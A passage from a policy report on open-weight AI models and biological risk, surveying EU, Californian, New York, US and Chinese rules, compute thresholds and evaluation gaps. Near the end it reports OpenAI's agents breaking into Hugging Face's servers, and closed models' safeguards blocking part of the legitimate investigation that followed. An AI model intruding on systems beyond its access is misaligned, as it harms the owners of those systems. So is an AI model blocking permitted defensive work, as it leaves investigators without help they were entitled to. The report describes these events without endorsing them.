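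On this view, special handling is a limited part of a larger defence. It helps most against isolated people with little training, in the months before an open model can do what the restricted one can. Screening DNA orders and responding quickly to outbreaks help regardless of which model an attacker used, if any.

### What the laws require

A rule that bound every developer would deal with the objection more directly than one company's policy does. Three laws or codes now address biological risk from general-purpose AI, and all three can apply to open-weight developers.

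The European Union's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has the broadest requirements. It covers the most capable models and lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as one of four types of risk that developers must always assess. A company that signs the code agrees to set out in advance how much risk it will accept, test its model against that limit, report to the EU's AI Office, and hold the model back if the risk is too high. Its safeguards must be robust enough for the way it plans to release the model, and the code mentions attacks that use retraining, so a developer would struggle to meet that standard by teaching a dangerous open model to refuse.

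Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign in 2025, but the underlying duties in the AI Act are compulsory for any developer that offers such a model in the EU, including a foreign one. The Act exempts open models from some paperwork, but not if they pose a "systemic risk", which it presumes when training used more than 10^25 calculations. The European Commission gained power to enforce these duties in August 2026. It can order a company to withdraw a model, but that wouldn't remove copies people have already downloaded.

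California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on developers disclosing safety information. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue that uses more than 10^26 calculations to train a model must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and follow it. These risks include expert-level help with a biological weapon that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The developer must also report serious safety incidents to the state. The law doesn't prescribe any particular safeguard or forbid the release of a dangerous model. It has no exemption for open-weight models.

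SB 53 doesn't count a risk as catastrophic if it comes from information that the public can already get in a similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". A company can therefore cite a library, but not a rival's chatbot, to show that its model's answer adds no catastrophic risk. Otherwise, each new model could look acceptable because the last one was equally dangerous.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, closely follows California's law and takes effect in January 2027. It also requires large developers to publish and follow a safety plan, and it gives them 72 hours to report a serious incident. Neither law has a general exemption for open models.

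All three rules use computing power to decide who is covered, so an efficient developer may fall below the threshold. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per active parameter per token. DeepSeek reported that V3, a leading open model of late 2024, had 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which implies about 3.3 × 10^24 calculations. That is a third of the European threshold and about 3% of the American ones. The largest open models of 2026 are much bigger, but smaller models are also improving, so a fixed threshold may miss some that have become dangerous. A well-funded laboratory that sells little is also exempt under California's and New York's revenue test.

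### American and Chinese policy

No US federal law imposes similar duties on AI developers. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encourages open-weight models and addresses biological risk mainly through DNA screening and government testing of advanced models. CSIS supports the plan's emphasis on biosecurity and lists funding for NIST first among its recommendations. In December 2025, an executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, which makes the future of the state rules less certain.

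Export controls offer limited help because American export law generally does not cover published information. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that they can still work, but only if applied at the right points. The House committees' report recommends building an American alternative to Chinese open models, tracking which models American organisations use, and penalising companies that copy American models. These steps mainly address economic dependence and security.

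A Chinese national standards committee also advised developers, in its 2024 AI Safety Governance Framework, to exclude sensitive data about biological and other weapons from training, but the framework is not binding. China's compulsory rules for generative AI apply to services for the public in China and mainly cover the content those services produce, so they do little to control what a foreigner does with a downloaded model.

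Chinese leaders have also promoted open release. In July 2026, the day after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai to seize the opportunity to encourage open source, though he warned about the pace of AI, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls the risks of open models an area of mutual interest between countries, because the models cross borders and no single developer can control them. The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold further talks, Axios reported that month, but this is still far from a shared standard for releasing models.

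### How far common rules could help

Most open-weight developers don't yet do the testing that a common rule would need. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the paper's criteria for evaluating the risks specific to open release, and most met none. Requiring such tests by law would at least identify dangerous models before anyone could download them.

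Requiring tests is easier to defend than prohibiting open models. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit them, arguing that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. CBS News reported that Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, turned to open models to investigate a break-in to its servers by OpenAI's agents, after the safeguards on leading closed models blocked part of the investigation. Scientists who can't get verified access have a similar interest in keeping open models available.

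*Beyond the Binary* (2026) rejects a simple choice between open and closed models, and a rule could do the same by restricting only models that fail a test for dangerous biological help. Such a rule could be useful without every country's agreement, but its effect would depend on the most capable developer that ignored it. Suppose the leading open developers, four months behind the frontier, all complied, and the best developer that didn't was ten months behind. The rule would then delay the open release of dangerous capabilities by another six months. If even one of the leading developers ignored it, the rule would add no delay, however many others complied.
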